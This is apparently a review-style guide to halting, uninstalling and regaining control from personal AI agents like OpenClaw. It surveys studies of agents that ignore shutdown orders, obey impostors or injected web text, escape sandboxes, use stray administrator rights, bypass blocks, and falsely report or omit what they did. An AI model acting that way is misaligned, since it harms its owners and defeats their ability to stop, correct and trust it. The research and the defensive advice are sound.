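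Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences should become more willing to shut down. He also shows that those who claim AI could cause a catastrophe because people could not turn it off rely on assumptions they haven't defended. In experiments he describes, leading models often kept working after a shutdown warning until researchers told them clearly how to comply. That result is a good reason to doubt that models have a general drive to survive, but it is less help to someone whose agent has misread an instruction or is following an attacker's.

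These models also describe idealised decision-makers. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The models show which design choices give an agent a reason to cooperate, but measuring how often real agents cooperate requires experiments.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven current models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some models confirmed the signature and still continued, often because they put the task first. One model, warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out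 of budget".

Without the signature check, the failure rate reached 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. A model that cannot tell who is speaking will tend either to ignore its owner or to obey strangers. The signature check helps considerably, but even a 1% failure rate is poor for an emergency stop.

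### Switches inside and outside the agent

A switch is inside the agent if the agent's own software has to receive the order and carry it out, and outside if something else stops the agent or takes away its access. The "external" kill switches that Lee, Kim and Park (2026) test in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* are inside by this definition, because they are text the agent must read and obey.

| Switch | What has to work | What can continue |
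|---|---|---|
| Chat message to the model | Chat connection, harness and model | Everything, if the model ignores it |
| Stop command handled by the harness | Chat connection and harness | Scheduled jobs and separate programs |
| Ending the agent's processes | Operating system and the owner's login | Separate programs, and the agent if something restarts it |
| Holding down the power button | Hardware | Use of copied tokens on other machines |
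| Revoking tokens from a clean device | The account provider | Work on local files |

The first two switches are inside the agent and the other three are outside it. An owner who suspects a hijacking needs both the power button and revocation, because each handles problems the other misses. An outside switch can still fail if the agent has added a start-up entry, which is a practical example of Carey's robot finding a way around the button.

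### How much an agent does before it stops

Even a reliable switch takes time to use. A simple sum gives the number of actions an agent takes after trouble starts:

actions = rate × (time to notice + time to reach the switch + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent acts once every 2 seconds. The owner takes 60 seconds to notice the problem and 40 seconds to reach the computer, and the agent's processes take 5 seconds to end. The agent takes about 52 actions in those 105 seconds. If someone has copied its token and uses it at the same rate for another 30 minutes, that adds 900 actions.

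With these numbers, cancelling the token promptly matters far more than reacting faster. Halving the time to notice would prevent 15 actions, while ending the session along with the processes would prevent all 900. Slowing the agent to one action every 20 seconds would cut the two figures to about 5 and 90, but its useful work would also be ten times slower. Trying a switch that doesn't work adds to the delay. Yue's four messages spanned three minutes, enough time for another 90 actions at the faster rate.

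The sum counts actions, but a single action can do serious damage. The agent that wiped a drive in Greece did it with one command, which no owner could have interrupted in time. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes a machine's emergency stop as a backup, not a primary means of reducing risk. For an agent, the primary protection is to limit what it can delete or send without approval, and to keep a copy of the files somewhere it cannot reach.

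## Experiments on agents with wide access and on ways to halt them

A stop order that the agent has to read works only when the model obeys it, and Biyani and colleagues found that models sometimes continue anyway. Other researchers have put stop orders on web pages, or have given agents email, files and a command line to see how the agents would use them.

### Stopping an agent with text on a page

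KILLBENCH, a set of tests by Lee and colleagues, measures whether text on a web page can make an agent abandon a harmful task. The researchers had each agent browse a copy of a website and gave it one of 550 harmful requests, such as harassing someone, collecting personal details or scanning the site for security holes. They disguised the requests with known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They then put text meant to stop the agent in the second page it opened, and recorded whether it quit at once, quit partway or carried on to the end.

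The experiments used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant altered to remove its refusals. Some agents refused the request before they reached the stop text, so the main score excludes those runs. If 100 agents start, 40 refuse before reaching the text and 30 more quit as soon as they read it, the score is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate | Harmless tasks GPT-5.2 still finished |
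|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string tuned on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98.1%, for a Grok-4.3 agent that could also see images of the pages. Averages by model ranged from 8.9% for Gemma4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. When the agent's starting instructions told it to ignore stop messages on web pages, the best text halted only 16.4% of runs and the direct order 7.7%. Those runs are the closest match to a hijacked agent, since an attacker could add the same instruction. Rates in real use would probably be lower still, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent received the text.

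This method suits a website's operator better than a locked-out owner. The operator can put the text where an agent could do the most damage, such as the payment page. An agent that is deleting files on a laptop may never open anything the owner can edit. The owner could leave a note in a folder and hope that the agent reads it, but this is the same approach as Yue's messages, and slower.

The stop texts also halted harmless agents, which is a serious drawback for a website but not for an owner who wants everything to stop. The bigger problem for the owner is that the texts only pause the agent, because the harness keeps running.

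### Impostors and locked-out owners

An agent that takes orders by chat also has to determine who is allowed to give them. Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers probe six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026, mostly through email and the chat service Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The researchers were trying to break the agents, and one success was enough for a finding, so the study shows which failures are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

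One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the person who owned an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's orders, it began preparing to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access.

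A stranger could therefore use a chat-based off switch or take control of the agent from its owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord unless someone had stolen the owner's account, but other services may not have an equally reliable ID.

Another test, with two agents called Doug and Mira, came close to that situation. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and said that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The agents correctly refused to believe this, but they checked by asking Andy's Discord account, which the thief would have controlled if the story had been true. When the researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, they rejected those too.

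An owner who really had lost those accounts would probably have got the same answer. Arguing with the agent is therefore a poor way to regain control of it, and the owner is better off working on the machine itself or going to the account providers.

An outsider can also keep influencing an agent after the conversation ends. One researcher persuaded Ash to save in its memory a link to a set of online rules that the researcher could edit. Later versions of the rules led Ash to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the Discord server. An owner who checked the memory file would have found the link but not the harmful instructions, which were on the researcher's page.

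### Agents that said they had finished

A researcher who was not Ash's owner sent it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the password was gone.

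The agent was asked to delete a message, but it cut off its own access to email instead. Chris, the owner, checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He also had to reinstall the mail software.

Ash made a similar mistake in an argument about privacy. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. It couldn't keep that promise because its software gave it no way to block incoming messages. It also told a researcher that it had deleted their details, but it had only removed them from its memory files. They were still in the conversation that the model was reading. When Chris told Ash that it could stay on the server, it immediately dropped its promise to leave, so it wasn't defying its owner.

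An agent's message that it has stopped, uninstalled itself or deleted a password is therefore not evidence that it has. The model can generate that message even if the command failed, did less than reported, or never ran. The owner needs to check somewhere the agent doesn't control, as Chris did.

### Loops, and agents that waited for instructions

A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill for text. That is only a few thousand words a day, so the cost was probably small, but the instructions did not say when to stop.

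The programs the agents left behind are a bigger concern for an owner. Flux set up a scheduled job to keep checking for messages from Ash. In a separate test, a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file. Ash started two background scripts with no condition for stopping and reported that setup was complete. When asked what ten such requests would do, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and leave programs that were hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running.

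The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other without end, panicked and took Flux down, but it later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. An owner can therefore report a runaway agent in good faith and be wrong about the cause.

Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely acted without instructions. Even when told to work independently, the agents usually went back to their owners for detailed directions. This may be partly because wake-ups and scheduled jobs often failed to run, but the team saw no more initiative after updating OpenClaw to fix this. The finding is further evidence against the story that u/sam_altman, an agent using the same software at about the same time, planned a lockout on its own. Six agents are a small sample, though, and newer models may take more initiative.

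### How agents respond to ordinary errors

Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a nonexistent web page or a denied permission. Their main experiments used OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, along with Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, in four different harnesses. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent took or planned at least one action that the researchers' grading system rated medium or high in severity.

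Some of these actions would matter on a personal computer. When the file that GPT-5 agents were supposed to summarise was missing, the researchers recorded 53 cases in 72 runs of agents getting into local material outside the task. When the task involved a protected file, they recorded 44 cases in 72 runs of agents planning, trying or managing to use administrator powers. One agent that had been refused a file searched the machine's logs, discovered that it had administrator rights, and printed stored settings that included the researchers' OpenAI key.

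The 65% figure depends heavily on the mix of errors. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors involved a missing web page, an error that often led agents to search widely. Jha and colleagues found only six actions of medium or high severity among 72 runs in which a program lacked a component it needed, and only four among 72 runs with an incomplete web page. The ratings also cover some fairly mild behaviour, such as advising the user to loosen a file's permissions.

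A language model did the grading, but human experts agreed with its categories 96.5% of the time. It found only one medium-severity action in 406 successful runs without errors. The contrast matters more than the exact percentage because an agent that behaves well when everything works may behave quite differently when it runs into an obstacle.

The agents left about half of their medium- and high-severity actions out of their final reports, including 41% of those that succeeded. A smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.8 found such actions in 53 of 80 runs, and the agent left 32% of them out of its reports. Half of the runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal, which increased the number of actions from 39 to 52.

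In one of those runs, the agent found its access to a website blocked. It stopped and noted the problem, but the goal mode prompted it to continue. It got around the block, then saved instructions for doing so in its memory. The final report included the bypass but not the saved instructions, so an owner who read only the report would not know that the memory needed cleaning.

An agent can accidentally get its user's account blocked. In an early trial, Jha and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 agent for a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. While looking for it, the agent read every text file in the researcher's public code collections. One of them was a well-known AI safety test containing requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

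Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as normal runs, and runs with unsafe actions also tended to be longer. A harness could therefore stop any task that ran much longer than usual, without input from the model. Jha and colleagues tested this on their data and found that it would also cut off a lot of useful work.

### Passwords, sandboxes and other limits

Jha and colleagues showed agents using administrator powers that they happened to find. Those powers can matter a great deal if someone hijacks the agent. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues tried to break into two commercial agent products for IBM, and ran their own commands on the computers that hosted both products (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026).

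One product relied on a developer's approval for safety. The researchers bypassed this by putting instructions in text that the agent read but that did not appear on the page the developer saw. Asking the owner to approve each task is therefore weak protection if the owner and the agent see different things.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. They concluded that a hijacked agent could change the user's password and gain lasting control of the computer if it ran with the owner's privileges, outside a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can reach), on a computer that accepts administrator commands without a password. The first condition is typical of OpenClaw, and the second is the default for its main session. The team inferred this from the design and did not demonstrate it in either of its break-ins. An owner can remove the third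 condition by requiring a password for administrator commands and keeping that password from the agent.

Switching to a more cautious model may not be enough, because the harness matters too. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 attack tests on six related agents. With the same Kimi K2.5 model, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in the variant KimiClaw. These percentages probably come from few attempts, since they would fit one and eight successes out of twelve, but the gap is large.

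The newest Claude models seem to respect limits better than earlier ones. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

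Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report for the news site Help Net Security.

Both reports probably describe the same test. If so, the higher figure is how often a model reached outside, and the lower one is how often it misused what it found. The improvement since Mythos 5 is large, but an owner may not want an agent looking through private folders even if it takes nothing. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it could behave worse on a real laptop.

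O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. Owners can also describe the rules to their agents, but a rule given in conversation can disappear when the harness shortens the text, as happened to Yue.

The description given to a model can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The incidents are weak evidence about an ordinary owner's agent, because the models were running without the security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. They are better evidence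 that the system should enforce the limits a model is told about.

The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company found the fourth only after it discovered transcripts that the search had missed. An owner trying to work out what an agent did will usually have much less evidence.

### What these experiments leave out

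None of the three studies shows how long someone without technical training would take to realise that an agent was misbehaving, or what that person would try first. Shapira and colleagues recruited AI researchers to test the agents, and the owners could work directly on the machines that ran them. Jha and colleagues gave each agent its task and let it run with no one there to notice a problem or answer a question. KILLBENCH does not include an owner.

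None of these experiments used a real phone. The agents worked in virtual machines, containers and copies of websites, which researchers can delete and rebuild. A phone has stricter limits on what apps can do, but its account lock could make resetting it and starting again much harder.

Most of the experiments also end when the agent stops or the task runs out of time. The closest Shapira and colleagues come to studying recovery is their account of fixing their own agents. When chatting with an agent didn't solve a setup problem, they had a separate coding agent work directly on the first agent's virtual machine, which was usually more successful. But they still had access to that machine, and they did not test whether an owner could get back in after an agent had changed the password, or how many scripts, saved instructions and copied tokens the owner would fail to find afterwards.

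## Stopping and removing an agent while the owner can still log in

An owner who can still log in can stop an agent, uninstall it and cancel its access with ordinary tools. However, stopping an agent always leaves something behind, and some of what is left can restart it. OpenClaw's documentation covers these leftovers in unusual detail, but the owner still needs to check that the agent has stopped.

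### From a chat message to the power button

The table goes from the weakest stop to the strongest for an OpenClaw agent. None of them cancels a token that somebody has copied.

| Stop | What it ends | What can continue or come back |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" sent in chat | The current task, queued messages and any helper agents | Background services, scheduled jobs, other conversations |
| Stopping the gateway normally | All conversations and most background programs | Detached programs on a Mac, "durable" jobs |
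| Force-quitting the gateway | The gateway itself | Some commands, and the gateway if something restarts it |
| Disconnecting the internet | New decisions by a model on a company's servers | Commands under way, an agent with a local model, a gateway on another machine |
| Cutting the power | Everything running on the device | The gateway, interrupted tasks and missed jobs at the next start |

A chat message cancels the running task only if the whole message is a phrase the harness recognizes. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 such phrases in English, including "stop", "abort" and "please stop". By default, the harness passes any other message to the model between steps, as guidance for the task in progress, so the model may ignore a message like "Stop deleting my email".

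This rule probably explains why Summer Yue's messages failed. Until late February 2026, the harness recognised only `/stop` and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. None of her messages matched, so the readers who said that a plain "stop" would have worked were probably right. In release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "do not do that" and "stop openclaw", both of which she had typed, along with phrases in other languages. The release notes don't mention her, but a connection is likely given the timing and wording.

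Other harnesses use different commands. In Hermes, another personal agent, `/stop` kills all background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Ctrl+C cancels the current work, but stopping background helpers requires pressing a different key combination twice within three seconds. An owner should look up the stop command before giving an agent important work.

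In OpenClaw, `/stop` also clears queued messages and cancels any helper agents the main agent started. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* adds that the harness reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it failed to stop. This report is better evidence than a model's output saying it has finished, because the harness counts what it cancelled.

Background services are a bigger gap, because the model can keep a program running after `/stop` by starting it as an independent service, such as a small web server. OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool* allows up to 16 of these services per conversation, with no time limit by default, while ordinary commands end after 30 minutes. The official advice is to ask the agent to kill the services, which is little help if the agent has stopped obeying. Resetting the conversation also ends them, without the model's cooperation.

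To stop the gateway, the owner types `openclaw gateway stop` in a terminal, the window for typed commands. On newer installations, the owner may be able to just press Ctrl+C in the window where the gateway is running, because the Quick Start in OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) keeps the gateway in an open terminal window and makes the background service a separate choice.

A normal stop also ends the background programs that OpenClaw tracks. On a Mac, however, a program can detach itself from the command that started it. OpenClaw can then no longer track the program, so a normal stop doesn't end it. "Durable" jobs on Macs and Linux also keep running after a normal stop, because they run outside the gateway so that they can survive its restart. Restarting the device ends them. On Linux, their names begin with `openclaw-proc-`, which makes them easier to find.

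Force-quitting the gateway through Activity Monitor on a Mac or Task Manager on Windows works even when it ignores a normal request to quit. On Linux, force-quitting also stops the gateway's ordinary commands, but on a Mac a command can keep running until it next tries to write output.

Force-quitting can also be less permanent than an explicit stop. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) introduced a feature that resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, and the harness may treat a force-quit as an interruption. An explicit stop is final for helper agents. If the gateway lost a command when it stopped, it can also notify the model at the next start, and the model may run the command again.

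An owner with a few seconds to spare should therefore send "stop" before force-quitting. During a mass deletion, it makes more sense to force-quit immediately, then remove the start-up entry before the gateway restarts.

An older chat command, `!stop`, killed processes without giving them time to close their files. OSV's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026) classifies this as a security flaw in versions before 2026.3.24, partly because an attacker could trigger it. Designers of factory machines face the same trade-off between stopping immediately and shutting down cleanly.

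Disconnecting the internet helps when an agent is sending messages or relies on a model running elsewhere. Unplugging the router is safer than using the computer's Wi-Fi menu, because an agent that can run commands may be able to turn Wi-Fi back on. Disconnecting also cuts off the owner's chat commands, so the owner has to be at the machine to do anything else. If the gateway runs on a rented server or another computer, disconnecting the laptop doesn't stop it.

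Cutting the power stops every program on the device, but an agent may run the jobs it missed when the device starts again. A later release of OpenClaw added a setting that skips recurring jobs missed while the gateway was off, which suggests that the gateway may otherwise run them at start-up. Anthropic says in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that its Cowork assistant skips a scheduled task while the computer is asleep and runs it when the computer wakes.

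It is safest to keep the device offline when turning it back on and remove the start-up entry first. On a Mac, OpenClaw's entry belongs to one user account, so logging in to a different administrator account should avoid starting the gateway. If the computer no longer reaches a login screen, the owner needs a recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs.

### Removing OpenClaw in the right order

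Before deleting anything, the owner should write down every account and service the agent could use. OpenClaw's data folder is often the best list of them, and the transcripts in it may be the only record of what the agent did. The owner can copy the folder to an external drive, but the copy may contain working passwords and keys, so it needs to stay offline.

The official procedure from OpenClaw then has four main steps:

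1. Stop the service with `openclaw gateway stop`.
2. Remove the start-up entry with `openclaw gateway uninstall`.
3. Delete the data folder, normally `.openclaw` in the owner's home folder, and any workspace stored elsewhere.
4. Remove the program with the tool that installed it, usually by typing `npm rm -g openclaw`, and delete the Mac app if there is one.

Stopping the service first prevents it from writing new files during the clean-up. Removing the program last keeps its uninstaller available until the other steps are done. An owner with several OpenClaw profiles has to repeat the process for each one, because each has its own data folder and can have its own start-up entry.

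The command `openclaw uninstall --all` combines most of these steps. Adding `--dry-run` shows what the command would delete without deleting anything. If the uninstaller cannot stop the service, it keeps the data and reports a failure, so the owner should read the final message. According to OpenClaw, even a successful run leaves the command-line program in place, and the owner removes that separately.

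If the program is already gone, the owner can remove the start-up entry by hand.

| System | Entry to remove | Command | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS (launchd) | `ai.openclaw.gateway` | `launchctl bootout gui/$UID/ai.openclaw.gateway` | Delete the matching file in `~/Library/LaunchAgents`, and any whose name starts with `com.openclaw` |
| Linux (systemd) | `openclaw-gateway.service` | `systemctl --user disable --now openclaw-gateway.service` | Delete the service file, and look for an older `clawdbot-gateway.service` |
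| Windows (Task Scheduler) | OpenClaw Gateway | `schtasks /Delete /F /TN "OpenClaw Gateway"` | Delete `gateway.cmd` and `gateway.vbs` in the data folder |

The older Mac name is easy to miss because OpenClaw's May 2026 instructions included it but the October version does not. Someone who installed the program early could follow the current instructions correctly and still have an old entry.

As a last check on a Mac or Linux, the owner can open a new terminal window and type `command -v openclaw`. If this prints a file path, a second copy may still be installed. The check finds only the OpenClaw command, not anything else the agent installed or scheduled.

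### What OX Security found after uninstalling

OX Security's *You Can't Just "Delete" OpenClaw* describes a hands-on test of removal. The researchers deleted secret keys in OpenClaw's web interface, then found them still on the computer. An owner who did the same might reasonably have thought the keys were gone.

They also tried `npm uninstall -g openclaw`, a command recommended on Reddit. It removed the program but left a folder of keys and settings. It also removed the official uninstaller, so `openclaw uninstall` no longer worked. The researchers found no removal instructions on the project's GitHub page, which helps explain why someone might follow the Reddit advice.

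OX sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious. But its main findings are plausible, because an owner can check them in the folder and OpenClaw's documentation warns against removing the program first. OX apparently ran the test in early 2026, soon after the project took its current name, so later versions may handle deleted keys differently.

If the uninstaller is missing, the owner can now use an easier method from the official instructions, `npx -y openclaw uninstall --all --yes --non-interactive`, which downloads and runs a copy of the uninstaller even if OpenClaw is no longer installed. The command deletes without asking for confirmation, so the owner should save any needed files first. It needs an internet connection, so the owner should make sure the gateway has stopped before reconnecting.

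OX's clean-up checklist tells owners to delete `.clawdbot` and `clawdbot`, two folders that use an earlier name for the project, but omits the current `.openclaw` folder. An owner should check for all three. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that deleted keys remained in backup files ending in `.bak`, so removing the whole folder is more reliable than deleting individual keys.

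### Cancelling access to accounts

Deleting a token from a laptop doesn't cancel it, because the company that issued it still lists it as valid. The same applies to API keys, linked chat devices and logged-in browser sessions.

Theft from OpenClaw installations has been common enough to take seriously. According to Auth0, by February 2026 researchers had found more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, the main public collection of OpenClaw skills. These made up roughly a fifth of the collection, and nearly all of the malicious skills targeted the file where OpenClaw stored keys. Auth0 advises owners to cancel exposed keys. It sells a product that replaces that file, but the advice is sound even for owners who don't buy it.

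The owner should work from a clean device and begin with the main email account, since whoever controls it can often reset the passwords on other accounts. Changing the email password isn't always enough, so the owner also needs to sign out other sessions, remove unfamiliar connected apps, and check for forwarding rules that send copies of incoming mail elsewhere.

Chat services keep their own lists of connected devices. In WhatsApp, the owner opens Settings, then Linked Devices, selects the agent's connection and logs it out. Telegram has a similar list under Devices and Active Sessions. If the agent used a Telegram bot, the owner also has to revoke the bot's key, because ending a personal session doesn't affect the key.

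Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also connect to email or online storage. *AI apps want the keys to your computer* (Komando, 2026) directs users to Connectors or Apps in the assistant's settings. The assistant's company may hold that access on its servers, so deleting the desktop app doesn't necessarily disconnect the email or storage account.

OpenAI says that changing an account password logs out all current sessions, though this can take up to 30 minutes. People who sign in through Google or Microsoft have to change their Google or Microsoft password instead. OpenAI sends its reset link by email, which is another reason to secure the mailbox first.

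Some other services check a token with every request, so cancelling it works almost immediately. Others issue short-lived tokens that work until they expire, even after the owner has cancelled the refresh token. The owner should keep watching the account's activity page at least until those tokens expire and treat any new login as a sign that something is still connected.

Changing a password often leaves API keys working, so the owner should also delete the old key on the provider's website. The owner should create a new key only after removing the agent, because entering it into the same installation would give the agent access again.

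In an emergency, an owner away from home could also cancel the model provider's key from a phone the agent has never used. Once the provider rejects the key, an agent that depends on that model cannot choose new actions. Cancelling the key won't stop commands that are already running. OpenClaw can also switch to a backup model if the owner has configured one, so the owner has to cancel the keys for every model the agent can use.

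Auth0 recommends giving an agent separate tokens that expire and work only for particular tasks. A token that can read a calendar but not send email does less harm if someone steals it, and the owner can cancel it without disrupting everything else. OpenClaw originally kept all the keys in one file that every skill could read, which made it hard to know which accounts were safe.

### Designs that make removal easier

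Removal is simpler when the operating system keeps an agent's files, programs and permissions separate from the owner's. Windows, macOS and iOS all provide some of this separation, but their defaults differ and the protections don't cover every agent.

| Protection | Default | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows agent accounts | Off in the 2025 preview | Run under the owner's account |
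| Microsoft Execution Containers | Used only by software that adopts them | Run without a container |
| Mac Full Disk Access | Not granted to a new app | Get permission, or run through a program that has it |
| macOS 27 limits on other apps' data | On | Get permission in settings |
| iPhone limits on reading other apps' messages | On | Read copies of the messages on a Mac |

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving each agent its own user account without administrator rights. The owner can share folders with the agent, as with any other user of the computer, and withdraw access later. Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's, which makes it easier to find out what the agent changed. Agents that use this system must be digitally signed, so Microsoft can block one that turns out to be malicious.

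The agent also gets a workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn the feature on, but this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. An agent can then request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Newer preview versions let the owner choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent.

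In the preview, a computer wouldn't sleep while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, had an active conversation. Shutting down could also produce a warning that someone else was still using the PC. The warning referred to the agent's account, but an owner already worried about a hijacking could easily take it as a sign of an intruder. Microsoft's workaround was to close the conversations or quit Copilot before putting the PC to sleep or shutting it down.

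Komando recommends turning off the experimental Windows agent setting if nobody uses it. This limits Copilot and other agents that use the feature, but it doesn't affect a normal OpenClaw installation. A program running under the owner's account can usually open the owner's files without a separate agent permission.

In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which are meant to cover more programs. A developer writes rules for which files and internet addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces them. A light version restricts a single process, while a stronger one puts the agent in a separate session, away from the owner's desktop and clipboard.

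OpenClaw can use these containers through a newer Windows companion app, but older installations may still run directly under the owner's account. A container can limit damage to local files and make the agent easier to delete, but it doesn't cancel tokens the agent has already used or sent elsewhere.

On a Mac, the most important permission is Full Disk Access. Apple created it mainly so that backup programs could read protected files, but it can also expose email, messages and browsing history to an agent. In a notice to developers on 2 October, Apple said it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could receive this access, and that more capable AI agents would increase the risk (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). The notice gave no release date, so owners' Macs may not have the new controls yet.

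The notice didn't name any companies, but Gruber thought it was partly a response to Meta's agent Muse. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) describes a dispute in which the journalist Jason Aten said Muse had read and uploaded his private messages without permission. Meta said the agent needed both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. Aten said he had refused the connection but later found it turned on. Heer found the account unclear, and it doesn't establish how the setting changed, but it is a good reason for owners to check an agent's current permissions instead of relying on memory.

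Owners can remove an agent's Full Disk Access under Privacy & Security in System Settings. They should also check Accessibility, which can let an app control other programs, and Screen Recording. Removing an agent from these lists may not be enough if it runs through another program. Heer, for example, has given Full Disk Access to Terminal, and macOS generally lets commands started in Terminal use Terminal's permissions.

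macOS 27 also stops apps from opening other developers' app data unless the owner allows it in settings, as Crosley explains in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. Earlier versions asked for permission when an app tried to open the data. The new approach gives people fewer chances to click "Allow" without thinking, although an agent may report the blocked file as missing.

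Another macOS feature warns about programs that keep running after the owner quits an app. heise online's *Even more warning dialogs* reports that the warning in the first test version of macOS 26 let the owner allow this once, allow it always or force the app to quit. The warning could help someone notice a leftover agent process, but it also appeared for harmless programs such as Apple Mail, and people who see too many warnings may start dismissing all of them.

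iPhones have stricter limits. Gruber points out that an ordinary app cannot read the owner's Apple email or encrypted iMessage and WhatsApp conversations, even if the owner agrees to every permission request. Android also separates apps and asks for permissions such as camera access individually. Its accessibility permission is a major exception, because an app that has it may be able to read the screen and press buttons in other apps. The owner has to turn that permission on, and should turn it off before uninstalling a misbehaving agent.

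Removing an agent from a phone doesn't remove its access on other devices. An iPhone may block an app from reading iMessage, while an agent on the owner's Mac reads synced copies of the same conversations.

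## Getting back into a locked device and locked accounts

An owner who can't log in needs a way in that the agent has not been able to change. For a device, that usually means starting the recovery environment, and for an account, it means proving their identity to Microsoft, Apple or Google from a clean device.

### Why the account usually comes first

When someone sets up a Windows 11 laptop with a Microsoft account, Windows turns on encryption and attaches the recovery key to that account, according to Microsoft's *Device Encryption in Windows*. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, requires this 48-digit key after a security risk or a hardware change, and most repair tools need it too. If Microsoft sends its reset codes to a Gmail address, the owner has to recover the Google account first, then the Microsoft account, to get the key.

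A Mac owner can similarly reset a forgotten login password with either an Apple Account or a recovery key for FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption. On macOS 26 or later, a copy of that key may be in the Passwords app on the owner's iPhone, but only if the phone uses the same Apple Account as the Mac. A wiped Mac, iPhone or Android phone can also prompt for the account that was on it before.

TechRadar's *Warning* reports criticism that Microsoft doesn't explain clearly enough that losing the account can mean losing the data. The criticism is fair, because Microsoft cannot retrieve or recreate a lost recovery key, and an owner without one may have to reset the computer and lose every file on it. An owner who prints the key while everything still works won't need the account to get it.

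An agent with administrator rights could replace the BitLocker key, so that the copy saved in the owner's account no longer works. The recovery screen shows the ID of the required key, and the owner can compare its first eight digits with the IDs of the keys in the account. If none match, the agent may have changed the key, or the key may be in the account of whoever set up the computer.

### Windows

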